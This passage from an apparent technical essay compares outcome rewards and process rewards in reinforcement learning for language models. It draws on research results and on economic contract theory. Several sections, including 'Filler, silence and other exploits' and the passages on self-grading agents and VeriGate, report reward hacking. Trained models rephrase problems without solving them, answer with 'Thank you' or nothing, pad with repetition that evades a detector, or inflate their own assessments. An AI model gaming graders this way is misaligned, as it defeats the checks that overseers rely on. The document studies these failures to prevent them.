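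where Ṽmax is the largest guess. Without the guess, all states count and a second factor of H takes the place of β·Ṽmax. In a maze where the learner starts in the middle and the guess rules out one side, half of the states remain. By this term, it then needs half as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method in small mazes. For the guess, they used the true values multiplied by random errors. The method lost less reward than the same algorithm without a guess, and limiting the estimates usually helped more than adjusting the optimism. The gain was large in a corridor with a useless half and much smaller in one where every path led the same way. Very inaccurate guesses hurt most in corridors, where a few states lie on the only route.

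This analysis uses the guess in the exploration method instead of adding a bonus to the reward, so it supports the idea behind shaping more than it supports the 1999 formula. Gupta and colleagues remark that designers rarely use that formula. In most applications, designers write bonuses by hand and accept that these may change the goal.

### Mixed results in games and robotics

OpenAI (2018) compared shaped and outcome-only rewards in a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Its best program learned with bonuses for kills and other useful events. A program whose reward depended only on winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while partway through. It reached a skill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for the best program.

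OpenAI listed this among its surprising findings because the outcome reward had worked so well. The comparison is informal because it sets a single experiment against the best result of a longer project. A player keeps the bonus for a kill even after losing the game, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover such rewards. For the five-player version, the designers subtracted the other team's average reward to stop the program from finding situations in which both teams could collect bonuses.

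In robotics, outcome rewards did better in Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They started from the observation that a failed attempt at one goal is often a successful attempt at another. A hockey shot that misses to the right would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. Their method works in three steps:

1. The policy receives a goal as part of its input and attempts to reach it.
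2. After the episode, the program stores what happened, along with the rewards for the original goal.
3. It stores the same actions a second time as if the goal had been the state that the episode actually reached, so that the copy contains a success.

In a test task, the learner had to turn one string of n bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, and received −1 at every step until the strings matched. An ordinary learner succeeded only with strings of up to 13 bits. With the relabelled copies, it succeeded with strings of up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible values. A learner can also solve this task with a shaped reward based on the distance to the target, but Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that such a reward is harder to write for real tasks. An earlier project on stacking bricks needed a formula with five carefully weighted terms.

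They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. With relabelling, the arm learned better from pass/fail rewards than from shaped ones. They took this as a sign that shaped rewards often don't fully match what the designer wants.

The result doesn't show that outcome rewards alone beat shaping, since the learner also learned from a relabelled copy of every failed attempt. Relabelling works only when there are many possible goals and the learner can learn from actions it took while pursuing a different goal, which plain REINFORCE can't do.

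### Letting failed attempts keep their credit

Interest in partial credit has revived because a language model's success rate can shrink exponentially as reasoning problems get longer. Progressive point matching, a method Fu and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from one worked solution per problem. A language model breaks the solution into a list of intermediate results, called reasoning points. For a word problem about schools, one point is that the total number of schools is x + 8, and the last point is the answer, 3.

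The program divides each attempt into segments. At the end of every segment, a judge, which is another language model, counts how many of the n points the attempt has reached so far. If φ is this count, then

reward for a segment = φ(after the segment) − φ(before it)

The rewards add up to the final count, which lies between 0 and n.

On its own, this rule could penalize originality. A model that found the answer by its own route might match two of nine points, while one that copied the first eight steps and then failed would match eight. A shortcut rule prevents this by also counting a point as reached once the attempt has reached every point that depends on it. All points lead to the answer, so any attempt that gets the answer scores the full n.

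Fu and colleagues prove that this reward and the outcome reward have the same optimal policies, assuming that some policy reaches the answer with probability 1. No attempt can score more than n, and only an attempt that reaches the answer scores n, so a policy averages n if and only if it always succeeds.

If no available approach always succeeds, rewarding partial progress can change which approach ranks highest. Suppose a model has only two approaches to a problem with ten points. The first always scores nine points but never reaches the answer. The second succeeds half the time and otherwise scores nothing. The second has the higher average outcome reward, 0.5 against 0, but the first has the higher average point count, 9 against 5. A third approach that always succeeded would score 10 and rank highest under both rewards. But the point count would still rank the first approach above the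 second, so a learner that hasn't found the third could move in the wrong direction.

The 1999 formula avoids this problem by taking back all partial credit at the end. Fu and colleagues use the same bonus during the attempt but don't take it back if the attempt fails. In the wage advance analogy, the employer writes off the debt when a deal falls through, so a salesperson may start to prefer deals that reach the contract stage and never close.

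In return, credit that isn't taken back gives the learner a signal when every attempt fails. Suppose four failed attempts at a problem earn 2, 5, 5 and 8 points. If the points are fully taken back at the end, the totals are identical, and a method that compares totals within the group learns nothing. If the attempts keep their points, comparing each total with the group average of 5 gives −3, 0, 0 and +3. A bonus that is fully taken back can't provide this signal on average. When the policy has no chance of success, small changes in its parameters don't change the expected outcome reward. Because such a bonus preserves the differences in expected reward between policies, those changes don't affect the expected total either.

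Partial credit also makes the gradient less noisy. Let C be the number of points that an attempt reaches. If each step has a single right choice, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from one attempt, in the unsquared form that Fu and colleagues use, is

mean of C / standard deviation of C

when each step's reward goes to that step alone. For a hundred steps with 90% accuracy, the formula gives:

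| Structure of the task | Outcome reward | Reward for each point |
|---|---|---|
| Every step depends on the one before | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| A hundred separate problems | 0.005 | 30 |

In the chain, an attempt gets about nine steps right before its first mistake, and the learner can improve on all nine at once. If every action instead receives the fraction of points that the whole attempt reached, the ratio shrinks as 1/√n under the paper's conditions, still far more slowly than the exponential decline with outcome rewards. With a reward for each point, the ratio can also shrink as fast as 1/√n when many points depend on one that the policy rarely reaches.

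### Testing partial credit on hard problems

The clearest experiment used artificial math problems of adjustable length. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on 400 million tokens with each kind of reward. The table shows how often it solved problems of each length after training.

| Reward | Size 8 | Size 16 | Size 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
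| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Judge's view of whether each segment is correct | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Outcome rewards did slightly better than points for each segment on the shortest problems. On longer problems, outcome rewards achieved little, while points for each segment raised the success rate to 41.5% and 19.1%.

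The theory explains only part of this gain, because Fu and colleagues add the outcome reward to every segment's reward. Without that addition, the model solved 6.3% of the longest problems, barely more than before training. They found that the outcome reward helps the model learn to format its answer and finish within the token limit. Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, also removed most of the gain.

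Results on ordinary competition mathematics were less clear. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with points solved 25.8% of its training problems on the first try, compared with 20.3% for one trained using GRPO with outcome rewards. On held-out problems from the same collection, it led by 45.9% to 44.1%. It scored lower on the 2025 AIME (53.5% to 56.0%) but higher on another competition (37.9% to 35.4%).

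Partial credit helped more on problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts before training. With partial credit, about 95% of attempts contributed to the updates, compared with 0.2% under outcome rewards. The resulting model also did better than one trained with the strongest competing method, which gives the model the beginning of a solution.

One model was trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt and another with a limit of about 8,000. When both were tested with a limit of about 16,000, the model trained with the shorter limit unexpectedly did better. It never solved a problem during training, so it learned entirely from partial credit, in conditions where the assumption behind the optimality proof fails. The other model had learned to stop early and guess the answer, which Fu and colleagues attribute to pressure to finish within a limit that was barely long enough.

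## Process rewards: grading the steps

The term "process reward" covers two kinds of reward. A progress reward measures how much a step changes the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, while a correctness reward measures whether the step meets a standard of good work, whatever happens afterwards.

A step's correctness reward and progress reward can differ. If a model restates the question correctly before solving it, the restatement earns a full correctness reward but no progress reward, because it brings the answer no closer. If the model then guesses the right formula without justifying it, the step earns a progress reward because the chance of success rises sharply, although a strict grader would mark it down for correctness.

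Only a correctness reward is what economists call input pay, since it rewards the step itself. A progress reward spreads the reward for results across the steps. The difference matters when a model can fool the final check, because an accurate progress reward then rewards the step that fools it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that judging each action on its own removes this incentive, since the action's later effects don't change its reward. That holds only if the learner credits each step with its own grade alone. If it also counts the grades of later steps, it again has an incentive to steer towards situations where good grades are easy to get.

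Both kinds of reward usually come from a trained step grader, called a process reward model in either case. VinePPO gives progress rewards without a trained grader by restarting the model to estimate each step's effect.

### Why advantages add up and action values don't

A progress reward measures how much a step changes the chance of success, which depends on the policy that completes the attempt. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy μ, good or bad, can be used to measure progress. If the learner receives μ's advantage as its reward at every step, the policy that maximizes the total reward is also the best policy under the outcome reward.

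The proof uses an identity called the performance difference lemma. Let J(π) be the expected final reward of a policy π. Then

expected total of μ's advantages over π's episodes = J(π) − J(μ)

An action's advantage under policy μ equals, on average, the reward plus the change in μ's value function, which is the TD error. When these terms are summed over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the sum is on average the total reward minus μ's expected return, J(μ). The learner can't change J(μ), so this sum ranks policies in the same order as the total reward does.

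The action value, Q, is the expected reward after taking an action, without subtracting the value of the current state. Action values don't cancel when a learner adds them up, and Jia and colleagues give a two-step example in which adding them leads to the wrong policy. The learner first goes left or right, which earns nothing, and then picks one of two options. The options on the left earn 1 and 0, and those on the right earn 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ goes left and always picks the worse option.

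| Route | True reward | Total of μ's action values | Total of μ's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, better option | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, worse option | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, better option | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, worse option | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximizes action values goes right and earns 2/3 instead of 1. The action value of going right already includes the 1/2 that μ would earn from there, and the second step's action value counts the same reward again. The advantages match the true rewards exactly because J(μ) happens to be zero.

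Rewarding the same progress more than once also encourages padding. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem and writes ten steps that leave this chance unchanged. Using action values as rewards gives the model 0.9 for each step, or 9 in total, and five more empty steps would add another 4.5. Using advantages as rewards would add nothing for these steps, since the advantage of an empty step is zero.

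In practice, a grader only estimates the advantages. Jia and colleagues show that if the grader's root-mean-square error on the training data is e, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most 2·H·√C·e, plus any shortfall from imperfect optimization. C measures how well the data cover the states and actions that any policy might visit. This bound doesn't guarantee that advantages speed up learning.

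### Whose progress speeds up learning

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, looked for a policy μ, which they call the prover, whose advantages would help a learner most. The learner's own advantages add nothing new to the average update, because the outcome reward already pushes the policy in that direction. (Accurate estimates of them can still reduce noise, as a critic does.)

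A very strong prover is little use either, because it can solve the problem from almost anywhere, so no step changes its chance of success much. The same is true of a very weak prover, which fails from everywhere. One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to give the learner K attempts and keep the best, which turns a success rate of p into 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows how much credit a step would get from such provers.

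| Learner's success rate before and after the step | Learner's own progress | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00001 |

If the learner usually fails, a prover that takes the best of four of the learner's attempts nearly triples the credit for a useful step. But if the learner often succeeds, taking the best of 32 leaves the step with almost no credit, because the prover would almost always succeed without it. The steps that raise the prover's chance of success must also be roughly the ones that raise the learner's, or rewarding the prover's advantages will work against the outcome reward.

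Setlur and colleagues trained graders to predict the prover's advantages from sampled completions, so they needed no human labels for the steps. They tested these graders, which they call process advantage verifiers, on competition mathematics with models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

In one set of experiments, the grader guided a search without any change to the policy. The model proposed several next steps, and the program kept the partial solutions the grader rated most promising. This was over 8% more accurate than generating whole solutions and picking one with an outcome grader. It was also 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient according to the paper's abstract, but 5 to 10 times according to its results section.

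In the other set, the learner trained on the progress rewards together with the outcome reward. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter models became over 6% more accurate than with a learned outcome reward alone, and reached the same accuracy with one-sixth to one-fifth of the samples. That count excludes the samples needed to train the grader. The smallest model was the best prover for both learners, even though they overtook it within a few updates.

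Setlur and colleagues report that earlier attempts to train on automatically generated step rewards gained only 1% to 2% over outcome rewards. Later work has extended the approach to agents that act over many turns. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two systems from 2025 that give progress rewards. AgentPRM scores each action by its promise and its progress towards the goal, and the other system estimates the same kind of quantity from sampled continuations.

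### People who mark each step

Rewarding correct steps requires a way to judge whether each step is correct, and the first large experiments relied on people for this. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had a 70-billion-parameter model solve school-level word problems. Annotators compared the model's solutions with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, which they used to train a step grader.

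This is mainly a correctness reward, but it also partly measures future success, because the definition of a major mistake also included any step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer.

For comparison, they trained an outcome grader to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. Its scores estimate the chance of success, so they belong with progress rewards, although they give the chance at each step rather than how much the step changed it. Both graders could select among 96 finished solutions or supply the reward for further training.

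| Further training after imitating worked solutions | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, best of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| Keep solutions with the right final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| Keep solutions that the outcome grader prefers | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| Keep steps that the human-trained grader prefers | 34.4% | 12.9% |

The middle column shows the effect of training the policy alone. Human step labels did only slightly better than checking final answers, and worse than the outcome grader. The method in the last row comes close to rewarding only the steps, because the program treated every step as its own episode and kept the best of 96 candidates.

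Selection made a much bigger difference than training, but the choice of grader mattered little. For the model in the first row, 14.8% of answers were wrong with the outcome grader, 14.1% with the step grader and 22.3% with a majority vote.

Step feedback did more for the reasoning itself. Uesato and colleagues measured how often solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step. The rate was 12.4% for a model that started from five worked examples and trained on final answers, even after selection by the outcome grader. For models that had imitated worked solutions, it was 3.5% to 4.4% after selection. Training the first model against the outcome grader instead of the answer key lowered its rate to 5.5%. The outcome grader had apparently learned to recognize good steps, since its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Annotators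 disagreed a lot about wrong steps, so small differences in these rates mean little.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels on harder problems. They trained their step grader, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, on about 800,000 labels covering 75,000 solutions. A step counted as positive if it was correct and reasonable and moved towards the solution, so this too is a correctness reward that partly measures progress.

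"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its step grader only by having it choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not train the model that wrote them. The grader chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

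The two graders were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large step grader labelled the solutions in place of people, and all the small graders were trained on the same solutions. Step labels produced better graders than outcome labels at every amount of data. The gap was small when there were few labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference.

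The step labels were expensive, whereas an answer key needs only one short entry per problem. Lightman and colleagues collected nearly 1.1 million labels and discarded over a quarter of them, including those they used for quality control. Using the smaller models, they estimated that each label was worth about 2.6 ordinary ones when labellers were shown mainly wrong solutions that the current grader rated highly.

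### Filler, silence and other exploits

A grader that chooses well among finished solutions can still provide a poor reward for training. The solutions it ranks come from a model that was not trained on its scores, whereas training on those scores pushes a policy toward whatever scores well.

Steps can be correct without bringing a solution any closer. In the first phase of labelling for Lightman and colleagues, solutions continued from steps that the labellers had accepted, and often got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable steps that made very slow progress. No policy was being rewarded for these steps, but a correctness reward would have rewarded many of them. Setlur and colleagues saw the same problem in training. When they rewarded a learner with the action values of a strong prover, it learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. The prover could succeed from any rephrasing,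 so they all had high values.

How the learner combines the grades also matters. Lightman and colleagues scored a finished solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. An extra step can't raise the product, because no probability exceeds 1. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards, so an extra step with a positive grade always raises the total.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this sum for the failures of step graders in training. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest grade in the solution instead. A step up to and including the worst one gets the worst grade as its return, and later steps get zero. An invented solution with two planning steps, a miscalculation and a wrong answer shows the difference:

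| Step | Grade | Sum of this and later grades | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans the solution | +1.0 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| 2. Plans further | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3. Miscalculates | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 4. Gives a wrong answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Without a baseline, summing the step rewards makes calculating less likely but planning more likely, even though the attempt failed. PURE uses the minimum step reward instead, which makes every step up to the mistake less likely. It also removes the gain from adding planning steps, since they can't raise the minimum.

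PURE trained its grader on the labels of Lightman and colleagues, so its rewards measure correctness. When it summed the step grades, training collapsed by the 25th update, as the model learned to think about problems without solving them. By update 80, the model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. When PURE used the minimum step grade instead, training remained stable for more than 200 updates.

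Scoring a solution by its lowest step grade also has a weakness, because leaving out a risky step can raise the score but never lower it. At update 270, a model trained on step grades alone began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless opening a high grade even when no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation in every run that relied only on step grades. In another variant, the baseline penalized solutions with many steps, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step.

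Checking some final answers prevented the silence. When a tenth of the 8,000 training problems had an answer key, training stayed stable and gave the best average for all three models:

| Model | Answer key for every problem | Step grades only | Step grades plus key for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

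These are gains in the trained policy, measured at its best checkpoint. Runs with step grades also needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of runs with outcome rewards. The largest gain, five points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, came almost entirely from nine extra problems on the 40-problem AMC23. The average gain on the other four tests was 0.6 points. The other two models' gains were spread more evenly across the tests.

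Checking the final answer doesn't catch every kind of padding. In a run with doubled step rewards, Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, repetitive solutions that passed the check because they still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward when a detector flagged repetition didn't help much, because the model began to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

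### Why DeepSeek dropped step graders

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives several reasons, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. A learned step reward leads to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the grader's mistakes, and retraining the grader requires a pipeline. For R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek used no learned reward models and checked answers and formatting with fixed rules, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes.

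Judging a step is difficult mainly for correctness rewards. A progress reward needs only a final check and a place to cut the text, and a badly placed cut makes the credit coarser but not wrong. Reward hacking is a problem for any trained grader, whether it estimates correctness or progress. Setlur and colleagues kept their graders fixed and found that they still helped as the policy changed, which partly addresses the worry about retraining. PURE addresses reward hacking only with the help of checked answers.

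### Step grades only when every answer is wrong

A stricter design lets step grades count only when the final check gives the learner nothing to work with. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, add such a rule to GRPO:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and the program checks the final answers.
2. If some are right and some wrong, training proceeds as usual and ignores the step grader.
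3. If all are right, there is no reward signal and the program adds none.
4. If all are wrong, each step gets the sum of its own grade and all later grades in the attempt. The program subtracts the average of these sums over the group and divides by their standard deviation.

The rule works with progress or correctness rewards. It applies often. After one pass of ordinary GRPO training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still had no successful attempt on 39.9% of the MATH training problems.

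The experiments with that model show how much the gate matters. The averages below cover six mathematics tests.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final check only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final check only, with a correction to GRPO (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Step grades multiplied into one score, always | 10.0% |
| Step grades multiplied into one score, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
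| Separate credit for each step, always | 21.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Without the gate, both ways of using step grades did worse than the final check alone. With it, both did better than ordinary GRPO, and giving each step separate credit added about one point. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but these figures average the relative gains on each test. In percentage points, VeriGate gained 3.0 and 1.6 over GRPO. On the smaller model, more than two-thirds of the gain came from one test, AMC, and VeriGate led the corrected version of GRPO by only 1.2 points.

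VeriGate also sums grades, which caused the trouble in PURE's experiments. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or stretching all the sums for a problem by the same amount leaves the update unchanged, so a style that does this earns nothing. But a style that adds 0.1 to every step's grade shifts the sums unequally, adding 1.0 to the first step's sum in a ten-step attempt and 0.5 in a five-step one, so the proof doesn't rule out padding. The gate limits the damage, because padding can earn credit only on problems where every attempt fails.

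Graders are also least reliable on those problems. The main grader's scores matched the correctness of answers reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on two harder collections. Agrawal and colleagues checked for exploitation by scoring trained models with a second grader that had not been used in their training. A model trained on the multiplied grades averaged 0.51 with its own grader and 0.03 with the second. A model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it had adapted less to its own grader. Both models got fewer than 2% of the final answers right in this comparison, so higher step scores had not yet led to correct solutions.

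### Agents that grade their own steps

Steps in web browsing or household tasks are harder to grade than lines of algebra, and an agent's situation changes with every action. Wang and colleagues have the agent grade itself by writing a short assessment, before each action, of whether the attempt is on track. The assessment guides the next action, and the program converts it into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1 and adds that to the outcome reward. The added reward is meant to reward progress and needs no labels or separate grader, but the agent has to write extra text at every step.

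An agent that grades itself can cheat by giving itself undeserved favourable assessments. Twenty of them would earn 2.0, twice the usual reward for completing the task. The bonuses don't cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, so Wang and colleagues use them for only part of the training. The agent writes assessments from the start, but they earn nothing for the first 40 updates. Their weight then rises to its full value by update 50, stays there until update 70 and falls towards zero by update 80, leaving the outcome reward as the main training signal at the end.

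Wang and colleagues trained agents to write assessments, with and without rewards for those assessments, to separate the benefit of writing them from the benefit of rewarding them. The table gives success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Task | Outcome reward only | With assessments | With assessments and rewards for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 86.7% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
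| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 71.9% | 77.3% | 78.1% |

The step rewards themselves added 5.5, 2.4 and 0.8 points. On ScienceWorld and WebShop, most of the improvement came from having the agent assess its situation before acting. This changes what the policy does during an attempt and would help even if the assessments earned no reward.

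## Does slow learning justify rewarding inputs?

Slow learning costs money, and a designer who rewards good steps may reach the same goal with fewer episodes. The learner in the earlier cost table, with a noise scale of 1,000, needs 110,000 episodes in batches of 100. If process rewards cut the noise scale to 100, the learner needs 20,000. At $1.40 per episode, the price given earlier for long computer-use tasks, the cost falls from $154,000 to $28,000.

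Process rewards are justified only if they save more in training than the steps cost to grade, and if they lead to the policy the designer wants. The second condition matters more, because a wrong goal stays in the policy after the spending on training ends. Whether process rewards are worth that risk depends on why learning is slow.

### When noise has another remedy

A designer can remove much of the noise without changing the goal. In the task with a hundred yes/no choices, subtracting the expected reward lowers the noise scale from 10,099 to 99. Potential-based shaping and restarts from the middle of an episode also leave the best policy unchanged. A process reward should therefore get credit only for reducing the noise that these methods leave behind.

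Larger batches can average away the remaining noise but not a bias in the process reward, so the earlier break-even rule for critics applies here too. If process rewards cut the variance of a one-episode gradient estimate from V to V′ but add a bias with squared length b², they give the closer estimate only if the number of episodes per update, B, is small enough:

B < (V − V′)/b²

Suppose the true gradient has length 1, V is 100, V′ is 20 and b² is 0.1, so the bias is about a third as long as the gradient. The break-even point is then (100 − 20)/0.1 = 800 episodes.

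| Episodes per update | Squared error, outcome reward | Squared error, process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 800 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.102 |

With the baseline, V is roughly 100 in the task with a hundred choices. A designer who compared the process reward with plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline, would use 10,099 for V and get a break-even point of about 100,000 episodes. Nearly all of the process reward's apparent advantage in that comparison comes from leaving out the baseline.

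The break-even rule covers a single update. Over many updates, random errors partly cancel, while a constant bias pushes the policy the same way every time. In a simple case, the reward surface is a smooth hill with the same curvature in every direction, and the learner climbs until the true gradient exactly offsets the bias. The shortfall in reward from the top of such a hill is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so with b² = 0.1 the learner stops with 10% of its initial shortfall remaining.

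Noise keeps the learner moving around its stopping point, but it moves less with shorter steps. The table shows the average shortfall remaining after long training with 100 episodes per update.

| Step length, compared with the ideal noiseless step | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33% | 17% |
| 1/10 | 5% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 10% |

A batch of 100 is far below the break-even point of 800, so the process reward gives the closer estimate at every update. But with short steps, a learner trained on the process reward still ends at the worse policy. The outcome reward's advantage takes time to appear because shorter steps require more updates, and therefore more episodes. Real reward surfaces are also less regular than this hill, and noise can leave a learner at the wrong policy permanently.

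A designer can combine process and outcome rewards by using process rewards early and phasing them out, as Wang and colleagues did with their agents' self-assessments. The outcome reward can then correct the bias built up from the process rewards, as long as the policy still sometimes tries the better behaviour.

### Whether more compute settles the matter

The main argument for tolerating noise is that more compute can reduce variance but not bias. As budgets grow, noisy methods with the right objective should overtake less noisy methods with a slightly wrong one. The argument is stronger for a learner that is already good. A learner far from the optimum can improve even with a biased gradient, but as the true gradient shrinks, the same bias makes up a larger share of each update.

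Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO, which has a critic, and GRPO, which doesn't, partly supports this. GRPO usually caught up with PPO once batches were large enough, but not always on the longer HalfCheetah tasks.

More compute helps only if it grows faster than the noise. With a baseline, lengthening the hundred-choice task to a thousand choices raises V from 99 to 999, which moves the break-even point from about 800 episodes to about 9,800 if V′ and b² stay the same. But V′ and b² may grow too, since a grader's mistakes can also add up over a longer episode.

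Many designers also lack the compute for the large batches that would favour the noisier method. On the terminal tasks, PPO with small batches matched GRPO with larger batches using less than half the compute. This is a reason to accept some bias when compute is limited. It is weaker evidence for process rewards, because a critic predicts the outcome reward, while a step grader may reward something else. A designer short of compute therefore has reason to try a critic before a step grader.

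### No successes, or too few attempts

When every attempt fails, the outcome reward gives an estimate of zero in every episode, so there is no noise to remove or average away. The break-even rule doesn't help here, because an estimate of zero is very close to a tiny gradient but still gives the learner nothing to learn from.

Process rewards can supply the missing signal, as Fu and colleagues' partial credit did on problems a model had always failed. This is a good reason to reward steps, though easier tasks and worked solutions may provide a signal without changing the reward. The need is also temporary. Under VeriGate's rule, the outcome reward takes over as the model starts to succeed.

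Other tasks allow only a few attempts. A surgical robot can't learn by failing on thousands of patients, and a government can't try the same reform a thousand times. With ten episodes and the same V, V′ and b² as before, the squared error is 10 for the outcome reward and 2.1 for the process reward. The process reward would give the closer estimate as long as its squared bias was below 8, so the bias could be almost three times as long as the true gradient.

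A bias that long could point the learner in entirely the wrong direction. So when episodes are scarce, outcome rewards are nearly useless, but this doesn't make any particular process reward trustworthy. The designer needs some other reason to trust the grader, such as established medical knowledge or tests in a simulator. When carrying out an action is dangerous, process rewards have a further advantage, because a supervisor can grade the action before anyone carries it out.

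### What an extra signal is worth to an employer

Economic theory contains a general result in favour of watching the work as well as the output. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that an additional signal can make both employer and worker better off if and only if it is informative about what the worker did. This is the exact form of the informativeness principle. If x is output, y the signal and a the worker's action, the signal is uninformative when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

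f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Only h depends on the action, and h doesn't contain y, so someone who already knows the output can learn nothing more about the action from y.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns come from a component he doesn't control. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays him more when the failure was outside his control.

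Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect. For example, suppose that in the pay model from the start, with c = 1 and an output variance of 1, a supervisor also rates the worker's effort. The rating's error is independent of the luck in output, and pay depends on a weighted average of output and the rating, with more weight on the more reliable measure.

| Pay depends on | Surplus, risk-averse worker (r = 2) | Surplus, risk-neutral worker (r = 0) |
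|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| Output and a rating with nine times the variance | 0.179 | 0.50 |
| Output and a rating with the same variance | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The last column doesn't change because a risk-neutral worker can keep all the output and needs no protection from luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring such a worker brings no gains. A learner is also risk-neutral about its reward, so process rewards have no value to it as insurance.

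Rewards for inputs can still help teach the system, which the informativeness principle doesn't cover. Holmstrom's employer can't see the worker's actions but knows how they affect results. The designer of a learning system can see every action in the trajectory, but doesn't know which ones were good.

### When a worker cannot pay for bad results

The result for risk-neutral workers assumes that they can bear losses. Most real workers have limited liability, so the employer can withhold a bonus but can't make them pay for a disastrous year. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) studies a risk-neutral worker whose pay can't fall below zero.

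In their first example, effort raises the chance of high output from 1/4 to 2/3. If effort costs the worker C, the bonus for high output must be at least C/(2/3 − 1/4) = 2.4C to make effort worthwhile. The worker receives it two-thirds of the time, so expected pay is 1.6C. The employer therefore pays 0.6C more than the effort costs, even though the worker doesn't mind risk.

In the example, a second signal that helps to distinguish slacking from bad luck after low output is worthless to the employer, because pay after low output is already zero and can't go lower. A signal that helps to detect effort after high output can save money. Suppose a favourable rating accompanies high output 75% of the time if the worker has made an effort and 50% of the time otherwise. The employer can then reduce expected pay from 1.6C to about 1.33C by paying only when output is high and the rating is favourable.

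Limited liability therefore gives monitoring some value even with risk-neutral workers. But limited liability doesn't apply to a learner, which has no wealth to protect. A designer can use rewards of −1 as easily as rewards of 1, and with a baseline only the differences between rewards matter. Also, in Chaigneau and colleagues' model, information about the work is useless to the employer after low output, whereas VeriGate uses its step grades precisely when an attempt fails.

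### When the measure leaves something out

A worker often has several tasks, and the employer may be able to measure only some of them. Economists call this the multitasking problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers paid according to test scores. If the tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, strong incentives may lead teachers to put less effort into what the tests leave out.

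When risk plays no part, their formula for the best slope on the measured task comes down to

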